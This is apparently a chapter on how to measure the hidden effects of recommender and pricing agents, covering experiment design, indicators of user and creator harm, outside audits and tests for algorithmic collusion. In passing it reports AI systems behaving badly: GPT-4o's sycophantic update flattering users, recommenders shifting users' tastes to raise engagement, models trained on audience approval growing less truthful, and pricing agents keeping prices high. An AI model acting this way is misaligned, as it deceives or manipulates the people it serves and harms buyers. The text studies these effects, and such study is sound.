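The platform ranks videos for each user by a personal score. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it added a small bonus to the clips' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, while the other 90% kept the usual ranking. The bonus stopped once a user had received a clip. The researchers sampled 100,000 users from each group and followed them through the campaign week and the next eight weeks.

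In the sample, 18.5% of the treatment group and 2.3% of the control group received a clip. During the campaign week, the treatment group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its overall use was 2.18% higher. These averages include the many treated users who never received a clip. For users who received one because of the bonus, Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by an amount equal to 93% of the average. That percentage probably exaggerates how much those users changed their habits, since about a third of the sample never opened the app at night that week, which lowered the average.

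Late-night use was up 6.9% in the first week after the campaign and still up 3.6% in the eighth. The evidence for a rise in overall use is weaker. The estimated increase stayed between 0.8% and 1.0% for six weeks, but it was statistically significant at the 5% level in only three of them, and from the seventh week the researchers could no longer detect it.

Two checks support the conclusion that the clips caused the increase. Among users who never opened the app at night during the campaign, the groups behaved alike. Viewing of live streams, which the bonus did not affect, was also the same in both groups.

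The reason the effect lasted is less certain. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities and related entertainment. It rarely showed them such videos, so it collected little data to correct the mistake. The clips supplied that data, and the recommender adjusted its later choices. The researchers call this *forced exploration*.

Their main evidence is that the two groups' recommendations still differed after the bonus ended. Over the next eight weeks, games made up a 3.9% larger share of the treatment group's recommendations than of the control group's, anime a 2.5% larger share, and videos about cars a 1.8% smaller share. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the experiment tended to gain the most.

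The clips might instead have acted as advertising and made users more interested in celebrities. To check, the researchers analyzed what the platform recommended separately from how often users played it. Users became more likely to play recommended videos in almost every category, and the increase was not significantly larger in categories close to celebrity content. This suggests that the recommender's choices shifted the mix of videos more than any new interest in celebrities did.

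But the experiment had no group whose responses the platform kept out of training, so it can't show directly that the recommender learned from them. The campaign may also have got some users into the habit of staying up. The platform's scores depend partly on the time of day, so people who watch at 2 a.m. might receive more games for that reason alone.

Some of the detailed results also fit the explanation poorly. Celebrity entertainment's own share of recommendations rose only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than the share for games. As the researchers predicted, the estimated gain in celebrity recommendations was largest among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of such content, but the differences between users with different levels of prior exposure were not statistically significant.

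Interference probably made the measured effects too small. Both groups' behaviour fed the same recommender, so the control group's recommendations may have shifted in the same direction. Luo and colleagues expect this influence to be limited, because only 10% of users were in the treatment group and the bonus changed at most about one in 400 of a user's daily recommendations.

The platform's central business metric is time spent in the app, and by that metric the campaign succeeded. To see that it had failed, the researchers had to compare late-night use itself, and to see how long the failure lasted, they had to keep measuring for weeks. They measured how much people watched, but not how well people slept.

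### The chatbot update that users liked

An A/B test can also mislead by measuring the wrong outcome. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later.

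OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update generally did well on the company's standard tests, including those of the model's behaviour. Users in a small A/B test also seemed to like it, based on their ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but its release process had no test for it. The company gave users' positive signals more weight than the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

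OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The A/B test also counted users' ratings, so it was a poor check on a model trained to earn them. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

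OpenAI announced that problems with a model's behaviour could now block its release even if its A/B results were good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

This case involved one widely used model rather than a network, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that interference distorted the test results. A larger test of the same outcomes would probably have favoured the update too. Even experiments that capture shared effects cannot reveal harm in outcomes they don't measure.

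### Changing whole cities or communities

A company can capture effects on shared surroundings by randomising whole communities instead of individual users. Suppose the video app serves 40 cities, each with its own creators, and gives everyone in 20 of them the new ranking. Satisfaction falls to 57 in those cities, compared with 60 in the others, so the experiment measures the true effect of −3.

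A third group of cities, in which half the users get the new ranking, would show where the loss comes from. In these cities, users with the new ranking score 59.5 and their neighbours with the old one score 57.5, so the direct effect is +2. The neighbours also score 2.5 points lower than users in cities where nobody has the new ranking, which is the shared loss at half adoption.

The drawback is a large loss of precision. People in one city resemble each other and experience the same local events, so each extra user from that city adds little new information. If N users live in equally large cities of m users each, and ρ is the correlation between the results of users in the same city, the experiment carries about as much information as this number of independent users:

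N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 40 cities of 5,000 users and a correlation of 0.02 between users in the same city, the effective sample size is 200,000 / (1 + 4,999 × 0.02), or about 1,980. Doubling the number of users in each city raises it only to about 1,990. Spreading the original 200,000 users over 80 cities raises it to about 3,920, so adding cities helps far more than adding users.

With 1,980 effective users split equally between two versions, an experiment can reliably detect effects of about 0.13 standard deviations or more. With 200,000 independent users, it could detect effects a tenth as large. In the sleep-reminder experiment, the clips raised weekly late-night use by about 0.07 standard deviations and overall use by about 0.02. A 40-city experiment would probably have missed both, unless the researchers had used earlier data to reduce the noise.

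The method also fails if effects cross city borders. Most video creators serve a whole country, so a new ranking in 20 cities would also change what they make for the other 20. The shared loss would then cancel out again, moving the result back towards +2. Training one model on records from all the cities would connect them too. Oh and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that used whole countries to reduce such effects, but there are fewer countries to randomise and they differ more. Local services such as petrol stations or food delivery suit the method better.

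When companies compete, one company's experiment can also miss harm that they cause together. Suppose five equally large video apps share the same creators, each person uses one app, and the loss depends on the share of all users with the new ranking. If one app releases it to everyone, its users gain 2 points and lose 1, which takes them from 60 to 61, while users of the other four apps fall to 59. Each company's city experiment would correctly measure a gain of 1 point for its users, but if all five then release the ranking, everyone falls to 57. Only an experiment that changes all five apps in the same cities would measure the full loss.

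### Building separate markets inside one platform

A platform without local markets can create artificial ones by randomly dividing both creators and viewers into groups and showing viewers only creators from their own group. Promoted creators then compete with each other, as they would after full release, and can't take views from the control group.

Shen and colleagues measured the effect of this separation itself by running the same ranking in every group. They applied the split to new and little-known posts and kept the number of viewers constant. Viewers with access to 10% of creators spent 12.3% less time on such posts than viewers with access to 70%, and finished 19.0% fewer stories. In a smaller group with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, viewing time was 29.8% lower. Effects on the whole feed were about a tenth as large.

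Both groups in a real experiment have fewer posts to choose from, so most of this loss cancels out when they are compared. But the experiment then measures the effect in a market with less choice than users would have after release. The researchers estimate that each group would need 47% of all creators and viewers to keep the loss in viewing time to 5%, so only one such experiment could run at a time. They recommend city-style experiments if the catalogue divides naturally into nearly self-contained parts, and switching the whole market between versions over time if conditions are stable.

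### Switching a market on and off

A *switchback* experiment gives the whole market the new version in some periods and the old one in others, in random order. Everyone has the same version at any moment, so the comparison includes effects that pass between users. The method can work well for changes whose effects appear and disappear within minutes or hours, such as a new rule for matching drivers with passengers.

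It fails when the market has not recovered before the next switch. Suppose that in the video example, the catalogue's quality closes a tenth of the gap each day to the level it would eventually reach under the current ranking. If the company switches rankings daily, quality stays about midway between the two levels and is only about 0.26 points lower on days with the new ranking. The experiment then gives roughly +1.7, close to the misleading result of the ordinary test. With 30-day periods, comparing the final days of each period gives about −2.6, much nearer the truth. But half a year then contains only six periods, so a holiday or major news event could easily distort the result.

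Agents that learn can carry effects over for even longer. A marketplace might, for example, show sellers' pricing agents their rivals' prices in some weeks and hide them in others. Agents that had learned to charge high prices when they could see rivals' prices could keep doing so when they couldn't, and the experiment would underestimate how much hiding prices helps. Restoring the agents' earlier memories and settings at each switch would reduce this problem, but only the companies that run the agents could do it.

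### Holding users back, then treating everyone alike

A long holdout helps measure effects that build up slowly. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Collis) describes how platforms such as Facebook, which run thousands of A/B tests, exclude one group of users from all the tests to measure their cumulative effect.

A simple comparison with the holdout mixes the immediate effect of the new version with any lasting change in users. Hohnhold and colleagues found that the lasting change was often much smaller, and that ordinary fluctuations in the immediate effect could hide it. They solved this by adding a follow-up period after the treatment, in which both groups get the same version. The immediate effect then disappears, and any remaining difference comes from what the groups experienced earlier.

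Suppose that, after its ten weeks of alarming items, the invented news app showed the same alarming items to its readers and to a holdout group that had seen only calm ones. The click rate would be 14.0% for the readers and 10.4% for the holdout group, and the gap of 3.6 percentage points would show the self-induced shift.

Waiting months for a follow-up period is inconvenient, so the Google researchers added a second comparison. Each day they gave the new version to a new random group that had almost always used the old one, and compared this group with users who had been on the new version throughout. Both groups had the same version that day, so any difference in their behaviour reflected their different histories. Across ten changes to Google's ads, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level. Most of the long-term studies lasted about three months. *Focus on the Long-Term*,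 the paper on this method, attributes the changes to the quality of the ads that people had seen or clicked before.

A holdout of individual users still can't measure harm to the surroundings they share with everyone else. After full release in the video example, holdout users would score about 55 and everyone else 57. The company would conclude that its new ranking had added 2 points, although both groups scored 60 before the release. Hohnhold and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, that experiments on users can't capture how a change affects advertisers and publishers or how those businesses respond. A holdout of whole cities could include these effects if the businesses were local, but it would be as imprecise as other city experiments.

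Personalised recommenders make the follow-up period harder to interpret. Even under the same ranking rules, the two groups receive different items because the recommender has learned different things about them. A difference between the groups could therefore come from the users or from the recommender, as in the later weeks of the sleep-reminder experiment. A company could help separate the two by briefly showing both groups the same random selection of items. If the groups responded differently, that would point to a change in the users. A difference that appeared only in their normal feeds would point to the recommender.

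### Releasing a change in stages

Companies often release changes gradually, and a *staggered release* turns this into an experiment by giving the new version to cities in random order. Cities that don't have the new version yet show what would have happened without the change. Unlike a single before-and-after comparison, this separates the effect of the change from seasons and other events that affect every city. It also shows how the effect develops over time, because some cities have had the new version longer than others.

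The choice of comparison city matters if effects grow over time. Suppose the shared loss in each city increases by one point a month until it reaches five, so the total effect is +1 in the first month, 0 in the second and −3 by the fifth. One city adopts the new ranking in January and another in April. From March to April, satisfaction falls from 59 to 58 in the January city and rises from 60 to 61 in the April city. An analyst who uses the January city as the baseline would put the April city's gain at 2 points, because satisfaction in the January city is still falling. Comparing the April city with one that has not yet adopted the ranking gives the correct figure of +1.

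Once the release is complete, no waiting cities are left for comparison, so the company has to leave enough time between the first and last city for slow effects to appear. Choosing the first cities because they seem likely to do well also undermines the comparison. As in any city experiment, creators who serve the whole country can spread the effects to cities that are still waiting.

Many companies instead release a change to a growing percentage of users everywhere. In the video example, the difference between the groups stays at +2 as the percentage rises from 10% to 50%, but satisfaction in the control group drops from 59.5 to 57.5. A drop in the control group is a warning sign that most companies could check for with data they already have. A bad season could produce the same drop, so a company would need to vary the percentage at random between cities to find out whether its change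 was the cause.

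## Measuring what recommendation agents do to users and creators

Even a well-designed experiment misses harm that nobody measures. To find out how a recommender affects its surroundings, a platform or an outside auditor can track how satisfied users are, how their tastes change, how attention is divided among creators, who leaves, and what creators produce. Each of these environment indicators can mislead, and one can improve while another gets worse.

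### Asking users what they want

The most direct check on engagement is a survey. A platform picks users at random, shows each a sample of their own recommendations, and asks whether they want to see more like these. It can score yes as 1, indifferent as 0 and no as −1, then compare each ranking's average score with its click rate.

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user and the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. Users rated both sets in mixed order. On average, they slightly preferred the ranked posts, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the ranked political posts less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations.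 In Twitter's own A/B tests, people had spent more time on the service with the engagement-based ranking. A company that tracked only time spent, or even average satisfaction, would have missed that users wanted the ranked political posts less.

A feed that users approve of can still have bad effects. When the researchers re-ranked each user's 20 or so posts by what the user had asked for, the feed became less angry and less partisan. Most of that change came from removing posts by the other party's supporters. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

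The result can also depend on whether a company counts satisfied responses or calculates their share. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 60-day experiment on 8.5 million Netflix subscribers in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, and the other received every update Netflix released. The updates raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of positive ratings per user by 0.57%. But users gave positive ratings to a slightly smaller share of the titles Netflix asked them to rate. The ratio of positive to negative ratings did not measurably change.

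A service can be improving even when the share of positive ratings falls. A user who used to like 6 titles out of 10 and now likes 7 out of 12 has found more to enjoy, although the share has dropped from 60% to 58%. The six researchers, all of whom worked for Netflix, think people would otherwise have skipped the extra titles, but they could not establish whether those titles suited users better or worse. The ratings also leave out some disappointments, because Netflix asks for a rating only after someone has watched for long enough.

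A deeper problem is that people's answers reflect their tastes at the time. Readers accustomed to the invented news app might sincerely say they want more alarming stories. To learn whether the app made them want those stories, its operator has to measure how their tastes have changed.

### Comparing changed tastes with a neutral policy

A platform can't observe users' tastes directly, so it has to infer them from choices. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this before a company releases a new recommender. The paper represents a user's tastes at step t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and an item as a list of the same length, xₜ. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the item's value to the user.

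The method assumes that users are more likely to pick items that better suit their tastes. The researchers train a neural network on records of what users saw and picked, so that it learns to estimate the tastes that would explain each next choice. To test a new recommender, they let it offer items to simulated users, use the network to predict the users' choices and updated tastes, and repeat this for many steps.

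They then compare the predicted tastes with baseline tastes that they consider safe:

shift score = sum over all steps of (value of the chosen item under predicted tastes − value of the same item under baseline tastes)

A high score means users value what they get mainly because the recommender has changed their tastes. Carroll and colleagues used two baselines: the tastes users started with and the tastes they would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random.

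The verdict can depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose a user values cooking videos at 0.2 initially and at 0.8 after six months of a recommender that now shows little else. A random feed would have raised the value to 0.6, because the user would have come across some cooking videos and liked them. Each cooking video adds 0.6 to the score if the baseline is the user's initial taste, but only 0.2 if it is the random feed. The score is positive either way, even if the user is delighted to have learned to cook. Carroll and colleagues accept this and treat a high score as a reason to investigate.

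A random feed reflects whatever creators are making, so it is not a fully neutral baseline. If most creators have already switched to alarming stories, a random feed will habituate readers to them too, and the recommender's effect will look small by comparison. In a network of several apps, the other apps also influence what creators make and what readers like. Each company could then find that its users had changed about as much as they would have with a random feed, even though the apps together had caused most of the change.

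Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, comparing a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with others that planned ahead. One of those that planned ahead was also rewarded during training for items that users would have valued under the two baselines. The table shows the total value of the items users chose, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

| Recommender | Under users' current tastes | Under their initial tastes | Under random-feed tastes |
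|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning ahead, with credit for baseline value | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary forward-looking recommender would rank first on engagement, but users with their original tastes would have found its items worthless. The version trained with the baselines avoided this but got 30% less engagement.

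These figures rely on the true rules for how the simulated users changed, and no company knows those rules for real users. The network's estimates still ranked the recommenders correctly but made the most harmful one look much better, giving it a value of 2.05 instead of −1.09 under random-feed tastes. The method may therefore be better at choosing between two recommenders than at showing whether one of them has crossed a fixed limit. The researchers also designed the simulation so that recommenders would gain by changing users, which means the results don't show how often this happens on real services.

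Evidence from real data is more limited. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) analysed Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 using Barrier-to-Exit, which estimates how hard it is for users to change their preferences. The barrier rose significantly. But the analysis covered only users who had changed their preferences according to the same measure, and it had no comparison group with a neutral recommender. Amazon's customers and catalogue also changed a lot over that period, so the trend can't show that recommendations caused the rise. A long holdout would give better evidence if the platform also surveyed the people in it.

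### Whether feeds change political attitudes

Feelings towards political opponents are easier to study than tastes because researchers can ask people about them, but experiments on real feeds have had seemingly conflicting results.

In the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues, posts in the engagement-based ranking were angrier than those in the chronological feed by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other party, both by 0.24 standard deviations. Users felt worse about the other party after reading a political post from the engagement-based ranking than after reading one from the chronological feed, by 0.17 standard deviations.

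*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed what people saw and measured their attitudes afterwards. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans used X through a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility or anti-democratic attitudes, such as distrust of other people or support for undemocratic practices, and counted it as hostile if it had at least four. These hostile posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

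After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added more for others. Each group had its own control group with unchanged feeds. A week later, participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100.

| Change to the feed | Exposure to hostile posts | Warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
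| Fewer hostile posts | −91% | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts | +23% | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

The researchers compare each shift to roughly three years of change in American polarisation, but both intervals almost reach zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about five points less anger on a scale of 0 to 100, and those who saw more reported about five points more. By the final survey, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on emotions.

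Neither change had a significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, so a company that monitored only engagement would probably not have noticed the shift in attitudes. Hiding hostile posts could still reduce engagement. People who saw fewer of them reposted 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group, but the experiment was too small to distinguish even that gap from chance.

Large experiments during the 2020 US election found much less effect on polarisation. Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed in place of the usual ranking. They measured attitudes between two weeks and three months after the change and found no significant effect on hostility between the parties. Another experiment from the same project changed how much people saw from politically like-minded sources, and polarisation again stayed about the same.

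The studies disagree partly because their experiments changed different things. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts, brings in others, and changes much else besides, whereas Piccardi and colleagues altered hostile posts specifically. The studies also measured effects at different times. Milli and colleagues asked about feelings immediately after each post, Piccardi and colleagues after a week, and the election researchers after up to three months. A real effect could appear in the first two studies and fade before the third.

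All of these experiments also changed feeds for individual users, while creators kept writing for an audience that mostly had the usual ranking. Milli and colleagues point out that the election studies therefore can't capture any effect the ranking has by changing what people post. Their own study has the same gap, because its chronological feed came from accounts that users may have discovered through the ranking and whose owners may have learned what it rewards.

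The evidence indicates that hostile posts have a small, short-term effect on how people feel about their opponents. It doesn't show whether years of engagement-based ranking have made societies more divided, because that depends largely on how creators responded to the ranking.

### How attention is divided among creators

Creators respond to the audience they get, so a useful starting point is how widely a recommender spreads attention. A common measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of each creator's squared share of views:

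HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four creators each get a quarter of all views, the index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one gets 70% and the others get 10% each, the index is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally popular creators that would produce the same concentration, which is four in the first case and about two in the second.

A platform has to calculate the index both for each user and for all users together, because the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose three people each watch only one creator, and each watches a different one. Each person's index is 1, the maximum, but the index for the whole audience is only 0.33. A recommender then persuades all three to divide their time equally between the same two creators. Each person's index falls to 0.5 because they watch a greater variety, but the index for the whole audience rises to 0.5. *A survey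 on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes this pattern in research on two algorithms that recommend what similar customers bought. Both widened the range of products that individuals bought but concentrated sales overall.

The Netflix updates that Aridor and colleagues studied reduced the concentration index by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for what people watched. The most popular 5% of titles lost share to moderately popular ones, while the less popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing. Because the index squares each share, it depends mostly on the largest creators and barely changes when small ones gain or lose views. A platform that cares about newcomers should also report the share of views that goes to the less popular half of its catalogue.

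Several things can distort the index. It can fall because a popular series ended, or rise because a platform deleted inactive accounts. Counting every recommended item makes attention look more evenly spread than it is, because people mostly look at the top of a list. The index also covers only one service. If five video apps each promote different stars, attention could be concentrated on every app but fairly well spread overall. If they all promote the same stars, nobody can detect the overlap from one company's figures alone.

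### Who leaves

A platform can measure exits by counting the users who were active on a certain date and did not return within, say, 90 days. For creators, it can count those who have stopped posting. These counts matter in themselves and also help interpret the other indicators, since surveys normally reach only the people who stayed.

Suppose 70 users rate a service 70 out of 100 and 30 users rate it 30, for an average of 58. If 20 of the unhappy users leave, the average among the remaining 80 rises to 65, although nobody has become happier. Following the original 100 users and reporting those who left separately avoids mistaking the departures for an improvement.

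Average exit rates can hide losses in particular groups. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a recommender that predicts some groups poorly gives them less relevant items, so they engage less and the recommender gets little new data to improve with. The same happens to creators whose work it seldom shows, because its data don't distinguish work people dislike from work they have never seen. De Pasquale and colleagues argue that spreading attention more evenly may reduce engagement at first but can benefit a platform later by keeping creators from leaving.

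Unhappy users may stay because their friends do, and unhappy creators because they would lose their followers by moving, so a low exit rate doesn't prove that people are content. Exits also come late, so a platform that waits for them will learn of a problem only after some people have given up.

### What creators make

A platform can track changes in content by taking a random sample of all new posts each month and labelling them, for example as angry, misleading or carefully researched. Sampling only popular or recommended posts would mix changes in what creators make with changes in what the recommender promotes. Following the same creators over time also helps, because the average can change when careful creators leave, even if nobody else alters their style.

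The best-known case of creators reportedly adapting to a metric followed Facebook's announcement in January 2018 that its news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" over passive viewing. Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal used leaked internal documents to describe the scoring system. A like earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without comment five, and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how closely the people were connected. Before those adjustments, a quarrel with ten substantial comments would earn 300 points, three times as many as 100 likes.

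According to the Journal, Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism. The head of the online publisher BuzzFeed had complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. A party in Poland estimated that the ranking change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Facebook replied that people will exploit any ranking formula and that it had a team working to limit the damage. It also said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media and that a ranking change was not their source.

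The leaked documents show what the researchers concluded and what publishers and parties told them, but they don't prove that the new metric caused the shift. Parties may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own negative campaigning, and nobody had a comparison group of parties whose audiences kept the old ranking. A stronger test would be to rate how negative the parties' posts were before and after January 2018 and compare them with the same parties' posts on other services. If posts became more negative only on Facebook, that would suggest its ranking was the cause.

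Facebook had designed this metric to reflect users' wellbeing better than time spent did, but it counted hostile and friendly comments the same way and rewarded anyone who could provoke many of them.

*Auditing Engagement Incentives in the Kidfluencer Ecosystem* (Wei, Yang and Chen, 2026) measured the incentive facing creators of YouTube channels that feature children. The study sampled 5,051 videos from 79 channels and analysed views for the 4,208 videos on channels that centre on children. Software scored the risk that a video exploits the child from 0 to 1, using 33 automated checks of titles, thumbnails, descriptions and other data.

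Within the same channel, videos that used exaggerated emotion to attract clicks had 66% more views than others. Videos with scripted performances had 56% more, and those exposing private or medical moments had 40% more. Product placement made no significant difference. Videos at the top of the risk scale had 4.4 times as many views as those at the bottom.

The researchers checked the software against human judgements of 107 videos. Their published accuracy figures imply that it flagged 48 of the 50 videos that people considered exploitative, but also 23 of the other 57. This false-positive rate of about 40% is too high to justify acting against a channel without human review, but it matters less when comparing averages.

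Wei and colleagues could not see YouTube's recommendations, so the extra views could have come from the recommender, from subscribers or from people who found the title tempting. Parents may also put more effort into videos they expect to do well. The audit didn't measure whether creators changed their videos in response to views, but it shows that creators who watch their view counts would have a reason to make more of this material.

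LLMs could make such adaptation faster, because a company can train one directly on what audiences prefer. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 readers simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write like the winner. In the variant shown below, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. GPT-4o checked the texts for harmful content.

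| Share of texts with | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

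After training, Qwen's social media posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5% of the time, but the share containing disinformation nearly tripled. The models became less truthful in most of the tests despite instructions to stick to the facts. Llama's social media posts were an exception, becoming more popular and more accurate.

The results are less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods, and the method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. When El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated readers defined by traits such as age and income instead of life stories, populism and misrepresentation still rose, but election disinformation stayed level on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

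Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. This was the only test with human readers, and it did not check whether the more popular descriptions were less honest. El and Zou note that real audiences can draw on outside knowledge and may punish invented claims, which could weaken the incentive to make them. The experiment shows that training on audience approval can make a model less truthful without anyone intending it, but how far this happens among many competing creators remains untested.

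An operator of such a model can detect the problem by checking a random sample of its texts against the source material before and after each round of training.

### What outside audits can establish

Auditors without a platform's cooperation often create test accounts, give each a scripted history and record what the service recommends. For example, one group of new accounts might watch alarming videos for a week while an otherwise identical group does not. A consistent difference between the groups' feeds shows how the recommender responds to that behaviour. Each group needs several accounts, because even identical accounts may receive different items by chance.

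Test accounts can't show how common such feeds are among real users or how they affect people. A script doesn't get bored or change its tastes, and it may follow recommendations more consistently than any person would. Studies found that people often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Milli and colleagues recount that many people had earlier suspected YouTube's recommender of leading viewers to those channels step by step. An account programmed to click only on recommendations would not have revealed the other routes.

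Volunteers can donate records of what a service showed them, often through a browser extension like those in the Twitter and X studies. These records can show which content reached whom, and a survey can measure how people felt about it. If the extension also reorders the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers, as in the work of Piccardi and colleagues, researchers can measure effects on attitudes without the platform's help.

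But volunteers may differ from other users. In the study by Milli and colleagues, 53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national survey. The extensions also worked only in desktop browsers, so they missed what people saw in phone apps. Donated feeds omit the posts that the recommender didn't show, so it is hard to tell whether a feed is hostile because of the ranking or because most available posts are hostile. Piccardi and colleagues had to take the hostile posts they added from other participants' feeds.

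Another approach tries to identify a hidden recommender from users' behaviour alone. In *Why am I seeing this?*, Guidotti, Patania and colleagues (2025) train a separate model of user behaviour for each recommender that a platform might be using, and see which model predicts the behaviour best. They tested this on simulated data based on academic co-authorship records. In most cases, the model that assumed the correct recommender predicted best. The exception was a model with access to information about the future, which no real recommender has. However, the correct recommender was always among the few candidates tested. An auditor's list is unlikely to include a platform's actual recommender, so the best match could be wrong.

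Volunteers can donate their feeds from every app they use, which gives donated data an advantage over any single company's records. In the invented example, feeds and regular survey answers from a panel of readers could show that both news apps had moved to alarming stories and that readers had grown used to them. The data would not show how much each app had contributed, because measuring that would require changing what one or both apps displayed.

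## Testing whether pricing agents are competing

Pricing agents leave a more public record than recommenders because buyers can see the prices. But prices also rise for ordinary reasons, such as higher costs or a shortage. How well an investigator can rule these out depends on what the sellers must disclose. Some tests use only public prices, while others require a seller's own records or a working copy of its pricing program.

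High prices don't prove an unlawful agreement either. US law forbids competitors from agreeing on prices, but it allows *tacit collusion*, in which firms keep prices high by anticipating each other's reactions. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) explains that courts leave tacit collusion alone partly because no judge could sensibly order a firm to ignore how its rivals will respond. Courts can infer an agreement from parallel prices, but only with further evidence that tends to rule out independent decisions. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a company that adopts pricing software on its own therefore breaks no competition law in most jurisdictions, even if prices rise.

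### Screening public prices

An investigator with public prices and a rough idea of costs can check whether margins rose after sellers adopted pricing software, whether prices are unusually stable, and how prices respond when costs change. The two-seller logit market from the earlier simulations shows why the response to costs can be informative. Suppose both sellers' unit cost rises from 1.00 to 1.10.

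| Sellers' behaviour | Price before | Price after | Share of the increase passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 1.473 | 1.563 | 90% |
| Maximising joint profit | 1.925 | 1.953 | 28% |

Competing sellers can pass on most of a cost increase because their rivals raise prices too. Sellers already charging the price that maximizes their combined profit absorb most of the increase, because raising prices further would drive many buyers out of the market.

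The size of this gap depends on how buyers react to prices. In some markets a monopoly passes on more than the full cost increase, which reverses the pattern. Prices can also respond weakly for an innocent reason, such as a long-term contract that protects sellers from the increase. An investigator therefore needs to know something about buyers' demand and sellers' supply contracts before drawing strong conclusions from the response.

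Stable prices are even weaker evidence. Competitive prices are also stable when costs and demand are, and some of the LLM agents that Bichler and colleagues tested varied their prices but kept them high. Sellers' prices may also move together because the sellers share a supplier, face the same holiday demand or follow a large competitor's published prices. Following a competitor's prices, known as *price leadership*, is lawful if each follower decides for itself.

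### Petrol stations in Germany

The most detailed field study covers German petrol stations, which have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time since 2013. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that in local markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted pricing software. Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors.

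The researchers did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred it from changes in pricing. Clark and Ershov, two of the paper's four authors, describe the method. For each station, the team looked for the week with the sharpest change in each of four habits:

- how often it changed its price in a day
- how quickly it reacted to rivals' prices
- how strongly it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
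- how strongly it responded to local weather

They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes happened within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes occurred in summer 2017, when such software became widely available in Germany.

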